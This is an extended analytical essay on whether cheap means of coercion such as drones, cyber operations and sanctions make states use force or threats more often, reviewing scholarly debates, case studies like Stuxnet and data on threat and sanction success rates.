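The wargames included too few teams to establish how often states would retaliate for losing a drone. If one team in five would have proposed strikes after such a loss, there would still be about a 41% chance of four teams in a row holding back. Real incidents, such as those over Turkey and Iran, suggest that retaliation for a drone is unusual, but they are too few and too prominent to give a reliable rate.

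Deaths per strike also matter, and governments have some control over them. Civilian deaths per strike in Pakistan fell by about three-quarters after July 2011, so a state could strike twice as often under the later rules and still kill about half as many civilians. But total deaths per strike fell by less than a third, so doubling the strikes would kill about 40% more people overall, most of them alleged militants. Missions that only take photographs would add no direct deaths, and a drone strike that replaces a commando raid might kill fewer people than the raid.

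The calculation also treats each crisis as separate, which suits a border incident better than a war. Alnajar points out that the book's case studies end in May 2022, before Russia's bombardment of Ukrainian cities with Shahed drones and Iran's drone and missile attack on Israel in April 2024. Both governments sent large numbers of drones as part of an open conflict, so the restraint that follows the loss of a single aircraft had little effect on how many people died.

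## Do threats that are cheap to carry out succeed?

A state that gets its way by threat alone uses no force. If precise and unmanned weapons made threats more effective, a dominant power might buy more of them but fire fewer. Whether this happens depends on what a target can learn from a threat that its opponent could carry out while risking few of its own soldiers.

### What a target learns from a cheap threat

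A state that is bluffing can make the same threat as one that means it. Schelling argued that a threat becomes informative when making it involves "some cost or risk" that a bluffer would refuse to bear. Scholars call such an act a costly signal. *Deterrence in the Drone Age* (Zegart 2014) gives the example of the American garrison in Cold War Germany. Although the troops were not there to win a ground war, a Soviet invasion would have killed them and so drawn the United States into the fighting. That prospect helped convince Moscow and America's allies that Washington would defend Europe.

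A hypothetical example shows why low costs can weaken a threat. Suppose a sender either cares a great deal about a dispute and would accept a cost of up to 10 to win it, or cares little and would accept a cost of up to 2. A bombing campaign costs 1 and an invasion costs 5. Either sender would bomb, so the target can't infer from the bombing how much the sender cares. If the target can survive bombing but not invasion, it may reasonably hold out. If bombing cost 4 instead, a sender that cared little would not bomb, so the target could infer from the first raid that the sender cared enough to invade.

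The target in this example is sure that the attacker will bomb it but doubts that anything worse will follow. When bombing puts few of the attacker's people at risk, the target has no reason to change its mind after the raids.

### Nineteen American threats

In her 2016 book *Cheap Threats*, Pfundstein Chamberlain uses this reasoning to explain why weak states so often defy the United States, even though it usually carries out its threats. She argues that late in the Cold War Washington began to reduce the burden of war on itself by replacing conscripts with volunteers, hiring contractors, relying on precision air power and later drones, sharing the work with allies, and borrowing money instead of raising taxes. Targets could then gamble that the Americans would strike for a while and move on. In her case studies, Saddam Hussein in 1991 and 2003 and the Libyan leader Muammar Gaddafi in 2011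 expected the United States to "drop a few bombs and go home".

Her statistical evidence comes from 19 American compellent threats. Six of the 11 made during the Cold War succeeded (55%), compared with two of the eight made afterwards (25%). Even if the difference is real, it could be due to any of the changes she lists, only some of which involve weapons, or to the end of the Cold War itself.

In *Costly Signals, Coercion, and the Use of Force in U.S. Foreign Policy*, a review of the book, Sechser doubts that the success rate of threats really differed between the two periods. His test of the book's figures gives p = 0.198, meaning that if threats were equally likely to succeed in both periods, a gap at least this wide would occur by chance about one time in five. Fisher's exact test, which suits such small samples better, gives a probability of about one in three. Reliably detecting a true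 difference of this size would take around 40 threats in each period.

He also disputes three of the Cold War successes:

- **Korea, 1953.** Pfundstein Chamberlain credits a secret nuclear threat by Secretary of State John Foster Dulles with making China accept an armistice. Dulles gave the message to India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, who denied passing it on. China made no concession that it had not already agreed to.
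- **Jordan, 1970.** American warships went to the Mediterranean during Syria's invasion of Jordan. Sechser says their purpose was to deter the Soviet Union from interfering, and that mechanical breakdowns and Jordanian resistance stopped the Syrian tanks.
- **North Vietnam, 1972.** After heavy American bombing, Hanoi signed a peace agreement almost identical to one it had accepted three months earlier. By Pfundstein Chamberlain's own rule, a threat succeeds only if the target gives way before the sender carries it out.

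Without these three, the Cold War rate falls to three in 11, or 27%, almost the same as the later rate. Sechser does not call them clear failures, and other scholars read the Jordanian case differently. Haun counts it as a success in *Coercion, Survival, and War* because the threat of Israeli air power, backed by American forces, kept Syria from using its own air force and led it to withdraw. The Vietnamese case is the easiest to reject because the bombing had already happened.

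Sechser's review also questions the theory by asking why anyone would expect the United States to give up early if force were truly cheap for it. His answer is that force is "not cheap enough". Air strikes cost the United States little, but the long ground operations needed to impose its will on a stubborn government remain very costly. In 2011 President Obama announced that he would not send ground troops to Libya, which told Gaddafi the limits of American resolve. Clinton had set a similar limit when he began bombing Yugoslavia in 1999.

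Both explanations predict that a target will resist if it can survive the air strikes. If Pfundstein Chamberlain is right, a determined president could persuade the target by making a sacrifice. In Sechser's account of Libya, this would not have worked because there was no hidden determination to reveal.

Iraq's occupation of Kuwait is a hard case for both. Before the 1991 war, the United States sent thousands of aircraft, ships and troops to the region and then doubled its forces there. This costly signal showed that Washington was prepared to fight on the ground, but Saddam still refused to withdraw.

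### Threats that a state can keep carrying out

Amy Zegart, a political scientist at Stanford, reaches the opposite conclusion, that cheap weapons can make threats credible. She argues that a first move that requires sacrifice may show that a state is willing to start a fight, but not that it will continue. Voters tire of wars that kill their soldiers, and the target knows this. With drones, a state can threaten to strike "all day long, with no risk to me". Drones also save money. By her figures, a Reaper drone costs about $12 million, roughly what it cost to keep six American service members in Afghanistan for a year.

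In the earlier example, if a month of bombing causes the sender a loss of 0.1, even a state willing to bear a total loss of only 2 can keep going for 20 months. A target that cannot bear 20 months of strikes should give way whichever sender it faces. When force causes the sender little loss, whether a threat works therefore depends on whether that force, continued for long enough, can do more harm than the target will accept.

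To test the idea, Zegart surveyed 259 experienced foreign military officers taking courses at the National Defense University and the Naval War College in the United States between 2015 and 2017. Stanford University's *Armed drones changing conflict faster than anticipated, Stanford scholar finds* reports her conclusion that high-cost threats may be less credible than theorists had assumed, and that drones may show resolve better because a state can use them in a long campaign. She also names the certainty of precise punishment and the gap between what a drone campaign costs the sender and the target as advantages. Research on crime gives some support to the argument about certainty, since the likelihood of being caught usually deters people more than the severity of the penalty.

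The survey is weaker evidence than a record of real threats. The officers were giving opinions in a classroom, with nothing at stake, and few of them would ever decide whether their government gave in. Zegart's claim is also limited to drones then in development that could survive modern air defences, used against targets with no armed drones of their own. It does not cover the slower Predators and Reapers that the United States was using at the time.

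The United States used those slower drones in a long campaign in Pakistan, both to punish militants and to discourage others from joining them. *Is Technology the Answer?* (Walsh, 2018) reports that militant groups followed drone strikes with more terrorist attacks in Pakistani cities, apparently to show supporters that they could still fight. Strikes that failed to distinguish hostile groups from others also seem to have pushed groups with separate aims to work together. This is a correlation, and some of the attacks might have happened anyway. But if the prospect of endless strikes had persuaded militants to stop, one would expect attacks to fall.

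Walsh also cites studies in which killing or capturing leaders reduced later insurgent attacks and made terrorist groups end sooner. Brute force could explain these results as well as coercion could, because a group may fight less after losing its leaders even if none of its members has decided to give in.

### Why strength can make threats fail

*Goliath's Curse* (Sechser 2010) argues that strong states have trouble giving the assurance that Schelling thought every threat needs. A state strong enough to enforce one demand can make another, so the target has reason to resist the first to look like a difficult opponent.

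Sechser works this out in a version of the bargaining model with two disputes in a row. The sender does not know whether the target is tough, meaning war would cost it little, or weak. Suppose the sender has a 60% chance of winning a war, and the war would cost a tough target 0.1 of the prize and a weak one 0.3. In a single dispute, a tough target would give up to 0.7 of the prize and a weak one up to 0.9.

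Now suppose a second dispute may follow, worth half as much to both sides. A weak target that gives in reveals its weakness and will lose 0.9 of the second prize. If it fights, it appears tough and loses only 0.7. Fighting therefore saves it 0.2 of the second prize, which equals 0.1 of the first, so a weak target will now concede no more than 0.8 in the first dispute.

Sechser argues that military strength makes senders more likely to underestimate how much a target would lose by giving in. A sender that understood this loss would ask for less or offer something in return, and a weak target would still give in. In the example, a sender that overlooked the second dispute would demand 0.9, and even a weak target would refuse.

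He illustrates this with Finland in 1939. Stalin demanded a naval base, islands and a change to the border near Leningrad. He softened his terms several times, but the Finns still refused, and the Soviet Union invaded. It won more territory than it had first asked for, but perhaps 127,000 Soviets died.

As in the simpler bargaining model, lowering the cost of war makes threats fail more often, even if the sender makes no mistake. With the numbers above, a sender whose cost of war is 0.2 makes the larger demand if it thinks the target has less than a 40% chance of being tough. At a cost of 0.04, it does so if it thinks that chance is below 59%. If the chance is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100%, this drop in cost raises the probability that the first threat fails from 8% to 17%.

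Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro offer a simpler reason for resistance in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*. A target gains nothing by giving in to a strong state if it expects the state to make intolerable demands later anyway. In March 2018 they asked 1,028 Americans to imagine that in 2025 China demanded recognition of its claim to islands administered by Japan. They varied whether China or the United States was stronger in the region, and whether China had kept an earlier bargain with Vietnam or pressed for more. When China was stronger, people found its threats more believable and its promises less believable. When China had kept the earlier bargain, they trusted its promises more. They were more willing to accept its demand when they believed both the threat and the promise.

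The respondents were ordinary citizens of a superpower, and such threats are not usually aimed at superpowers. Two real cases suggest that leaders also worry about being attacked even if they comply. In the 1990s the Iraqi minister Tariq Aziz complained to UN weapons inspectors that no amount of compliance would guarantee Iraq against another attack. Before giving up his nuclear programme in 2003, Gaddafi sought assurances that the United States would not try to overthrow him. Eight years later the United States joined the military campaign against his government, and other rulers may remember this when they receive similar promises.

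Haun puts more weight on the size of the demand. A dominant power could often take what it wants by force, so it will settle for a concession only if the concession is large. But a large demand can threaten the survival of the target's government, and a government that can still resist is unlikely to agree to its own end. Haun counts 30 crises between 1950 and 2011 in which the United States threatened or used force against a much weaker state. The United States chose coercion in 23 of them, and the targets resisted about half the time. Threats alone failed in 13 of 19 cases.

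That is a success rate of 32%, close to the 35% that *How Coercive Diplomacy Works* (2025) gives for compellence in general. American threats may therefore be about as effective as most, and superior force does not seem to have made them much more effective.

### From failed threats to more force

If threats that are cheap to carry out fail more often, a state that would prefer to win without fighting will fight more often. The size of this effect depends on which success rates are right. Suppose the United States makes 100 threats and carries out every one that a target refuses. With Pfundstein Chamberlain's rates, it would use force 45 times under Cold War conditions and 75 times afterwards. With Sechser's revised figures, it would use force 73 times and 75 times, so almost all of the increase in Pfundstein Chamberlain's figures depends on three disputed cases.

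But states do not carry out every failed threat, and they have less reason to back down when force is cheap. If the United States had followed through on 40% of its failed threats when force was costly and 80% when it was cheap, its uses of force would have risen from 29 to 60 even with Sechser's figures. Those percentages are invented, but the example shows that cheap weapons could increase the use of force without making threats any less persuasive.

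States sometimes make threats with little hope or wish of avoiding war. Haun finds that since the Cold War the United States has abandoned coercion for brute force in five of 12 cases: Iraq in 1991, 1998 and 2003, Afghanistan in 2001 and Libya in 2011. In January 1991 the White House feared that Saddam would comply, because a peaceful withdrawal would have left his best troops intact. In 2003 George W. Bush counted on diplomacy to fail and so justify a war he had already chosen. Haun adds that a state preparing an invasion may as well make demands while its forces assemble, if doing so has little downside. Such threats lower the success rate, but their failure does not show whether targets believed them.

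Pfundstein Chamberlain suggests restoring some of the costs by bringing back the draft and paying for wars out of current revenue. This might make American threats more informative, because a president who accepted those costs would have shown real determination. The same changes would make many presidents less willing to fight, and their opponents would know that.

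## Do cyber operations replace military force or add to it?

Bombers and drones have to come within an enemy's reach, but hackers can attack from their own country. They can spy on a rival, temporarily disrupt its systems or, occasionally, destroy computer-controlled machinery. A dominant power that sabotages a factory this way instead of bombing it uses less force. If it hacks an enemy's radar so that its bombers can get through safely, it may become more willing to bomb.

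Cyber operations rarely work as threats, because they depend on secrecy. *The Subversive Trilemma* (Maschmeyer, 2021) explains that a victim who discovers an intrusion can delete the malicious program and repair the flaw that let it in. A state that announced exactly what it could switch off would tell the target what to fix.

Cyber operations pose a small danger to people on both sides. The attacker may have to risk an agent to get the program into a system with no internet connection. On the target's side, a blackout can kill. When Venezuela's power grid failed in 2019, hospitals struggled to keep equipment running and 26 people reportedly died, according to *Layered Ambiguity* (2026), from the London defence institute RUSI. Maduro blamed an American cyberattack, but most experts blamed a fire and a decaying grid.

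### Stuxnet

Stuxnet, which sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, was the first cyberattack known to have destroyed physical equipment. Most researchers attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither has admitted it. According to Zetter's *Sabotage at Iranian Nuclear Plant Was Likely Meant to Permanently Damage Centrifuges* (2021), its makers chose it over a military attack to hide their identity and avoid escalation. David Sanger wrote in the *New York Times* in 2012 that American officials also hoped it would persuade Israel not to bomb Iran. If so, it replaced force that a government was seriously considering.

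Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, used international inspectors' reports to estimate the damage. In late 2009 or early 2010, Iran replaced about 1,000 of the plant's 8,692 installed centrifuges (about 11%), the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. Up to 10% of these machines ordinarily broke each year, so Stuxnet may have done roughly a year's worth of ordinary damage in a few months. The plant's output of low-enriched uranium rose over the same period, although Iran later had to use more raw material for each kilogram it produced.

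In February 2011, the Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported the three analysts' updated conclusion that Stuxnet had delayed the plant's expansion but not the growth of Iran's uranium stockpile. In a review of 2011 on *David Albright's Blog*, Albright and Andrea Stricker wrote that Iran had "largely recovered". The stockpile grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013, according to the Cato Institute's *Cyberwar on Iran Won't Work. Here's Why*. It might have grown even faster without the sabotage, so this growth does not prove that the sabotage failed. But Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran's nuclear program?* reports that the researcher Ivanka Barzashka found little verifiable evidence of damage and thought Iran might have gained from the attack overall.

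Iran also became a more active cyber attacker. RUSI's *Fog, Proxies and Uncertainty* (2026) lists its attacks on the oil company Saudi Aramco in 2012, the Las Vegas Sands casino company in 2014 and the Albanian government in 2022. Nobody has shown that Stuxnet caused them, and Iran had other quarrels with all three targets. Stuxnet may have postponed an air strike on Natanz, but it did not remove the reason for one, and the United States bombed the site in June 2025.

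The political scientist Jon Lindsay concluded in *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013) that cyber weapons slightly increase the power of strong states over weak ones. He thought they were most attractive when deterrence was working, because states that fear open war have reason to look for milder options.

### Hundreds of incidents and few replies

Stuxnet was far more destructive than most cyber operations. The political scientists Ryan Maness, Brandon Valeriano and colleagues have compiled a record of 433 publicly known cyber incidents between rival states from 2000 to 2020, described in Modern War Institute's *Tracking Competition in Cyberspace* (2022). Spying accounts for 61%, simple disruption for 28% and more serious attacks, which degrade the target's systems, for about 11%. No incident rates above six on a severity scale where ten means mass death as a direct result.

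The previous version of the record, which ended in 2016, had 266 incidents. The number with a severity of four rose from about 53 in that version to 115 in the current one. Some of this growth comes from the four added years and some from a wider search of the earlier ones, so it overstates how fast cyber conflict was increasing. The European *Global Dataset of Cyber Incidents V.1.2* (EuRepoC, 2024) lists 2,889 incidents up to May 2024, but it also covers attacks by non-state groups.

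The target made a concession in 2.8% of the 433 cyber incidents, or about 12 cases. Threats of military force succeed about a third of the time, but the comparison is unfair because most of the cyber operations were spying and came with no demand. Even if all 12 concessions followed disruptive or degrading attacks, only about 7% of those attacks would have been followed by a concession.

*The Myth of the Cyber Offense* (Valeriano and Jensen, 2019) used the data for 2000 to 2016 and found that few operations led to a cyber response, and that attacks neither provoked nor deterred further attacks. Armed replies are rarer still. In May 2019 Israel bombed a building in Gaza that it said housed Hamas hackers, but the two sides were already exchanging fire. After Iran's cyberattack in 2022, Albania considered invoking NATO's mutual defence clause but expelled Iran's diplomats instead.

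Public records omit undiscovered operations, and a government can't reply to an attack it hasn't noticed. The low reply rate is therefore better evidence about low-level hacking than about what would follow a destructive attack on a major power.

*Why Cyber Dogs Have Yet to Bark Loudly in Russia's Invasion of Ukraine* (Kostyuk and Gartzke 2022) examined 11 years of cyber and military operations. It found that states rarely combined the two or used one in place of the other, partly because they are hard to coordinate and partly because they serve different purposes. *Fighting in Cyberspace* (Kostyuk and Gartzke 2024) argues that greater internet access makes a country more aggressive online, while the economic changes that come with it make military conflict less useful. A country could therefore hack more and fight less without using hacking as a substitute for force.

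Individual cases can still show a cyber operation replacing military force. Trump's 2019 cyberattack on Iran, which replaced air strikes he had already approved, is clearer evidence of this than Stuxnet.

### Would people want to hit back?

A cyber operation is less likely to start a larger fight if citizens see hacking as less provocative than bombing. In a 2019 survey experiment, Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider asked Americans how to respond to attacks that had the same effects but used different means. People were less willing to support retaliation for a cyber operation than for physical force, according to *Responding to Uncertainty*. *Hacking back may be less risky than we thought* (Marks 2019) quotes Schneider as saying that researchers increasingly agree cyberattacks "aren't unusually escalatory".

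In an earlier experiment, however, Kreps and Das's *Warring from the virtual to the real* (2017) found that support for retaliatory air strikes was much higher after cyberattacks that killed Americans than after those that did economic damage. Another survey, described in The World's *Ladder theory part II* (2022), found that support for harsh replies rises gradually as people judge an attack more severe, with no clear threshold. Its respondents generally preferred to answer a cyberattack with another cyberattack.

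People may also choose restraint when hacking is one of several options. The Monkey Cage's *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (2018) reports an experiment with 800 online respondents. Of these, 52% chose to de-escalate, 30% chose a minor diplomatic or economic escalation, and 18% wanted to go on the offensive.

The political scientists Lauren Sukin and Kathryn Hedgecock argue that denying responsibility for an attack makes retaliation more likely, though milder. These surveys mostly asked Americans, who are seldom the targets of American operations, so they provide little evidence of how a government in Tehran or Caracas would respond, particularly one that sees hacking as preparation for an invasion.

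### Looser rules after 2018

In 2018 the United States made cyber operations easier to approve, which allows a partial test of whether governments use them more when doing so is politically easier. Under a directive that President Obama signed in 2012, operations with serious effects needed wide agreement among government departments and usually the president's approval. In August 2018 President Trump replaced it with a memorandum that let the defence secretary approve many of them. Congress also classed secret military hacking as a traditional military activity, which exempted it from some of the rules for covert action.

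That year Cyber Command, the American military's hacking organisation, adopted a doctrine called persistent engagement. Its units would constantly confront rival hackers, in foreign networks if necessary, to stop their operations before they reached American systems, rather than relying on deterrence.

Cyber Command then became more active. It reportedly cut off a Russian disinformation company's internet access on the day of the 2018 congressional elections. Its commander told Congress in 2021 that the command had carried out more than two dozen operations to protect the 2020 election. The Record's *US used cyber weapons to disrupt Iranian air defenses during 2025 strikes* (2026) describes clashes with Iran's Revolutionary Guard and Iranian hackers before that election, and more operations before the 2022 midterms.

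The risk to American lives was close to zero before and after 2018, so it cannot explain the increase in operations. The rules for approval had changed, as they had before drone strikes rose in Pakistan and Somalia. But Russia's interference in the 2016 election had also given Washington a new reason to act, and a doctrine of constant engagement calls for more operations. The increase is consistent with the idea that governments do more of what is politically easy, but the new motive and doctrine could also explain it.

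Valeriano and Jensen warned that the new policy raised the risk of escalation without making operations more effective. The incident record they helped compile covers the first two years after the change. It still has no incident rated above six, but the number rated four more than doubled between its last two versions, and some of that rise may have come after 2018. *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020) argues that cyber conflict has been stable, in that a move by one side has tended to meet pressure back towards the starting point. In a serious crisis, however, fear of losing its own systems to a surprise attack could lead a state to strike first.

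### Why cheap operations tend to be weak

Maschmeyer, a researcher at ETH Zürich, compares hacking to older forms of subversion, such as planting a spy in a factory. Both look cheap because they turn the victim's own systems against him, and low-risk because the attacker stays hidden. Finding a weakness and exploiting it without being noticed takes a lot of work, though, and this forces a choice between three things that an attacker wants:

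- **Speed** is the time from starting an operation to producing an effect.
- **Intensity** is how much harm the operation does and how many targets it reaches.
- **Control** is the attacker's command over the system and over what happens to it.

According to Maschmeyer, a cyber attacker can maximise at most two of speed, harm and control. Hackers in a hurry have less time to study a system, so they make more mistakes. Spreading a program to more computers increases the harm, but also the chance that a victim notices it or that it reaches unintended targets. Preventing such accidents takes more preparation. Stuxnet's makers sacrificed speed and still lost some control, since the program spread well beyond Natanz and a Belarusian antivirus company found it in June 2010.

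He tested the argument on five major Russian operations against Ukraine, where a leading cyber power faced a much weaker opponent and had years to practise. They brought Russia little strategic gain. In December 2015, Russian hackers cut power to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers, but only for a few hours. In 2017, the Russian program NotPetya did far more damage and spread to companies around the world, including some in Russia. *Invisible Digital Front*, a 2017 study of Ukraine and Syria, likewise found that cyberattacks did not change how the two sides fought on the ground.

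Johansmeyer (2026), in *Small and Unthreatening*, published by an American military university, finds that the financial damage from NotPetya and two other outbreaks was smaller and more reversible than people had feared. He therefore recommends offensive hacking as a milder alternative to force. If he is right about the damage, hacking is safer than its critics think, but such limited damage also supports Maschmeyer's view that hacking seldom achieves much alone.

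In *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond*, Maschmeyer (2022) replied to a critique by Jason Healey and added that cyber operations become less effective as the attacker's goals become more important and urgent. On this view, hacking is least able to replace force in the disputes where a state would be most tempted to use force. A rich state can get around part of the problem by breaking into many networks years in advance. It can also use bombs for the destruction, so that the hackers' effects need to last only a few hours.

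### Hacking before the bombs

The United States has used cyber operations alongside military force at least three times since mid-2025. When it bombed Fordo, Natanz and Isfahan in June 2025, its hackers disrupted a military system connected to the nuclear sites, which helped prevent Iran from firing missiles at the American aircraft. This account comes from unnamed officials who spoke to The Record, though General Dan Caine, the country's top military officer, had publicly praised Cyber Command's support. It is unclear how much the disruption mattered, because Israel had already been bombing Iran's air defences for more than a week.

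The evidence on the seizure of Maduro in January 2026 is less clear. Caine said that Cyber Command and others had been "layering different effects" as the helicopters approached. Trump attributed the blackout in Caracas to "a certain expertise". According to HSToday, unnamed officials later told the *New York Times* that a cyberattack had cut the power. SC Media's *Cyber strikes during Maduro's capture substantiated* adds that hackers disrupted air defence radar, and that power returned to Caracas within minutes but took up to three days near the base. RUSI points out that American forces also had jamming aircraft and bombs designed to short-circuit power lines, and that the grid was already failing. It concludes that even if hackers caused the blackout, disabling the air defences and extracting Maduro depended on other capabilities.

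Cyber Command was also among the "first movers" in the attack on Iran on 28 February, according to Matishak's *Cyber Command disrupted Iranian comms, sensors, top general says* (2026). General Caine said it had helped disrupt Iranian communications and sensors. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets over the next 24 hours, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported.

Israel had prepared for years. Uren (2026), in *The Four Hour Cyber War on Iran*, relays *Financial Times* reporting that Israel used hacked traffic cameras and phone networks to confirm that Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, was meeting officials at his compound. A cyber operation then disrupted nearby phones so his guards could not receive a warning, and he died in the strike. The advantage faded quickly because bombing changed the daily routines the cameras had tracked, and about four hours into the attack Iran shut down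 the internet nationwide.

Iran's cyber response was relatively quiet at first. CSIS's *Demystifying Iranian Cyber Operations in the U.S.-Iran Conflict* (2026) suggests that air strikes and the internet shutdown may have disabled the equipment its hackers needed. Hacking is therefore an unreliable way for a weaker state to retaliate once a stronger one has started bombing.

In all three operations, hacking added to military force. Lieutenant General William Hartman, then Cyber Command's acting chief, told senators that the military now treated hacking "just like we would a kinetic capability", meaning like bombs and missiles. Washington has also become more open about its hacking, a change that Lawfare traces to Trump's remarks after the Venezuelan raid. By taking credit, the administration gave up deniability, which suggests that it expected little political damage from doing so.

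In the bargaining model, blinding a target's air defences makes war more likely because it lowers the attacker's expected losses while leaving the target's largely unchanged. The effect is probably largest against states with weak networks and few ways to hit back. Erica Lonergan, a former director of a congressional commission on cyber strategy, told The Record that she would not draw conclusions from Iran and Venezuela about a conflict with China.

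## Are sanctions used more because they cost the sender little?

Most cyber operations take a long time to prepare and do little lasting damage. By contrast, a government can announce sanctions in a day, and they can shrink a whole economy. Sanctions don't require the sender to deploy soldiers, so if a low human cost to the sender encourages coercion, we would expect governments to use them heavily.

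### The advantage of the dollar

Trade sanctions block imports or exports, sometimes of one product and sometimes of nearly everything. Financial sanctions freeze assets or stop loans and payments. Either kind can apply to a whole country or only to named people, companies and ships. When the US Treasury adds a person to its main blacklist, American banks must freeze any property they hold for that person, who still owns it but cannot move it.

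Much of the world's trade is priced in dollars, and most dollar payments pass through American banks. A bank in Dubai that moves money for a blacklisted company risks losing access to those American banks, so it will often refuse the customer even if no local law requires it to. Foreign banks therefore do much of the enforcement at their own expense. The European Union can do something similar with the euro, but a small state that sanctions a large one mostly loses trade.

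The sender's costs are mainly financial and thinly spread. *The Treasury 2021 Sanctions Review* (US Treasury, 2021) warns that small American firms may turn down foreign business to avoid the cost of complying with sanctions. It also notes that adversaries and some allies already use the dollar less, partly because of sanctions. If that continues, sanctions will lose some of their power, but a president who imposes them today will probably have left office by then.

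Sanctions cost the sender more when the target sells something the sender's voters need. In May 2026, while Iran's closure of the Strait of Hormuz kept oil prices high, the United States extended a licence for the sale of Russian crude already loaded on ships (Mayer Brown, *Russia Ukraine Sanctions Update*, 2026). High petrol prices are a likely reason, though not the only possible one.

### More sanctions, for several reasons

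The Treasury's review said sanctions had been "a tool of first resort" since the attacks of 11 September 2001. Morrison Foerster's *No Surprises, But Fascinating Statistics on the Growth of Sanctions* (2021) cites the review's count of blacklisted parties, which rose from 912 in 2000 to 9,421 in 2021. According to CNAS, the United States added another 2,275 in 2022, three times as many as the year before, and about three-quarters were connected with Russia.

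The latest release of the Global Sanctions Data Base, the broadest count of sanctions, lists 1,547 cases worldwide from 1950 to 2023 (Yalcin, Felbermayr and colleagues, *The Global Sanctions Data Base*, 2025). The number in force grew by 31% in 2021, 25% in 2022 and 23% in 2023, so it doubled in three years. The United States had sanctions on targets in 11 countries in 1950 and 113 in 2023. Its share of all sanctions rose from 32% around 2010 to 47% in 2020, then levelled off.

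These figures exaggerate the growth in pressure. American sanctions in friendly countries such as the United Arab Emirates usually cover a few people or firms that have helped others evade sanctions, and Yalcin and colleagues warn against assuming that economic harm grows in proportion to the number of cases. The data end in 2023, but the United States has kept adding names since. In May 2026 it blacklisted an Iranian currency exchange house and 19 ships, according to Steptoe's *Weekly Sanctions Update* (2026).

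*The US Treasury Review of Economic Sanctions* (2021), a post on the economics blog Conversable Economist, raises the question of whether sanctions have spread because they work or because they feel like a free way to "do something". Yalcin and colleagues found that governments seldom lift sanctions. This supports the second explanation, since we would expect it if keeping sanctions costs little and lifting them looks like weakness.

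Sanctions put no more of the sender's soldiers at risk in 1950 than they do now, so the low risk to soldiers cannot by itself explain a surge after 2010. Governments also had new occasions to impose sanctions, above all Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and the number of American legal powers to impose them grew from 69 to 176 between 2000 and 2021. An older dataset shows a less steady rise. Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi (2014), in *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005*, found that trade disputes caused most of the growth in the 1980s and 1990s, while sanctions over security, human rights and similar issues stayed roughly constant until about 2000.

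The sanctions on Russia allow a rough test of whether states sanction harder when it costs them less. Yalcin and colleagues estimated that the 2022 and 2023 measures cut Russia's trade with the sanctioning countries by about 24%, relative to its trade with other countries. The United States and Canada, which produce their own oil and gas, cut trade the most. Estonia and Latvia, which border Russia, were among the EU members with the smallest relative cuts. Poland, Britain and Japan do not fit this pattern. Poland also borders Russian territory but was among the strictest, while Britain and Japan were among the mildest. Both cost and how threatened a government feels seem to matter.

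### How often sanctions succeed

The best-known early estimate of how often sanctions succeed came from Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott, who examined 115 cases from 1914 to 1990 and counted 40 successes, or about 34%. They scored each case on how far the sender got what it wanted and how much sanctions contributed, so a case could count as a success even if sanctions had only helped bring about the result.

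Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, applied a stricter rule. The target had to concede a significant part of the demand after the sender threatened or imposed sanctions, and no other explanation could be more convincing. By this rule he accepted only five of the 40 successes:

| Pape's verdict on the 40 claimed successes | Cases |
|---|---|
| Force settled the outcome | 18 |
| The target made no meaningful concession | 8 |
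| A trade dispute, not a political one | 6 |
| Impossible to tell | 3 |
| Success for sanctions | 5 |

The cases settled by force included India's dispute with the princely state of Hyderabad, which Indian troops conquered in four days in 1948, and Nigeria's war against the breakaway state of Biafra. Pape wrote that Nigeria's blockade starved two million Biafrans but had little effect on the outcome, which 200,000 Nigerian troops decided.

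The original estimates of economic damage also support his scepticism. In 21 of the 40 claimed successes, the target lost less than 1% of its national income. A loss that small might win a minor concession, but it is unlikely to have brought down a government.

Elliott replied to Pape in 1998, and Pape answered in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*. Part of the disagreement is over which question to ask. Pape asked whether sanctions succeed without force, which is what matters if they are to replace war. Hufbauer and colleagues asked whether sanctions help, and sanctions can help a great deal without being enough on their own.

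Both counts also mostly leave out threats that worked, which is the selection problem Fearon found in records of crises. Drezner (2003), in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, reasoned that a target that would rather concede than suffer sanctions should concede when threatened with them, so most successes should come before sanctions are imposed. In an article submitted in 2001, Nooruddin found statistical signs of the same bias, since the unmeasured factors that made sanctions more likely also made them less likely to succeed.

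Morgan and colleagues collected threats as well as sanctions, 1,412 cases in all. Their counts, which treat a negotiated settlement as a success, give these rates:

| | Cases | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender only threatened sanctions | 567 | 262 | 46% |
| Sender imposed sanctions | 845 | 314 | 37% |
| All | 1,412 | 576 | 41% |

A study of only imposed sanctions would miss the 45% of successes that came before the sender imposed any. That is a large bias, though smaller than Drezner predicted. The success rate also depends on the definition of success. It falls to 27% if only concessions by the target count, and rises to 56% if settlements also count and cases with no known outcome are left out. Almost half of the cases are trade disputes, which Pape excluded, so these rates are weak evidence of whether sanctions can stop a war or remove a government.

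Whether sanctions work also depends on their aim. Djankov and Su (2024), in *The Effects of Economic Sanctions*, studied 30 years of sanctions and found that those meant to prevent or end wars, or to stop terrorism, had a significant effect. Sanctions imposed over human rights or democracy, or to destabilise a government, tended to fail.

A government can reasonably use sanctions even if they usually fail. Baldwin, a political scientist at Princeton, separates whether sanctions work from whether to use them, which depends on the alternatives. Suppose that sanctions have a 10% chance of winning a prize and cost the sender 1% of the prize's value, while a war has a 60% chance and costs 55%. Sanctions are then worth 9% of the prize to the sender, and war only 5%. This calculation includes only the sender's costs.

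### Deaths in the target country

Estimates of the economic damage vary widely. *Sanctions and Imports of Essential Goods* (2022) lists one study in which sanctions slowed growth by about two percentage points in each of the first two years, and another in which losses under UN sanctions totaled 26% over ten years. Some targets find other trading partners. Yalcin and colleagues found that trade with China, India and Turkey had become so much easier for Russia that it may even have gained overall.

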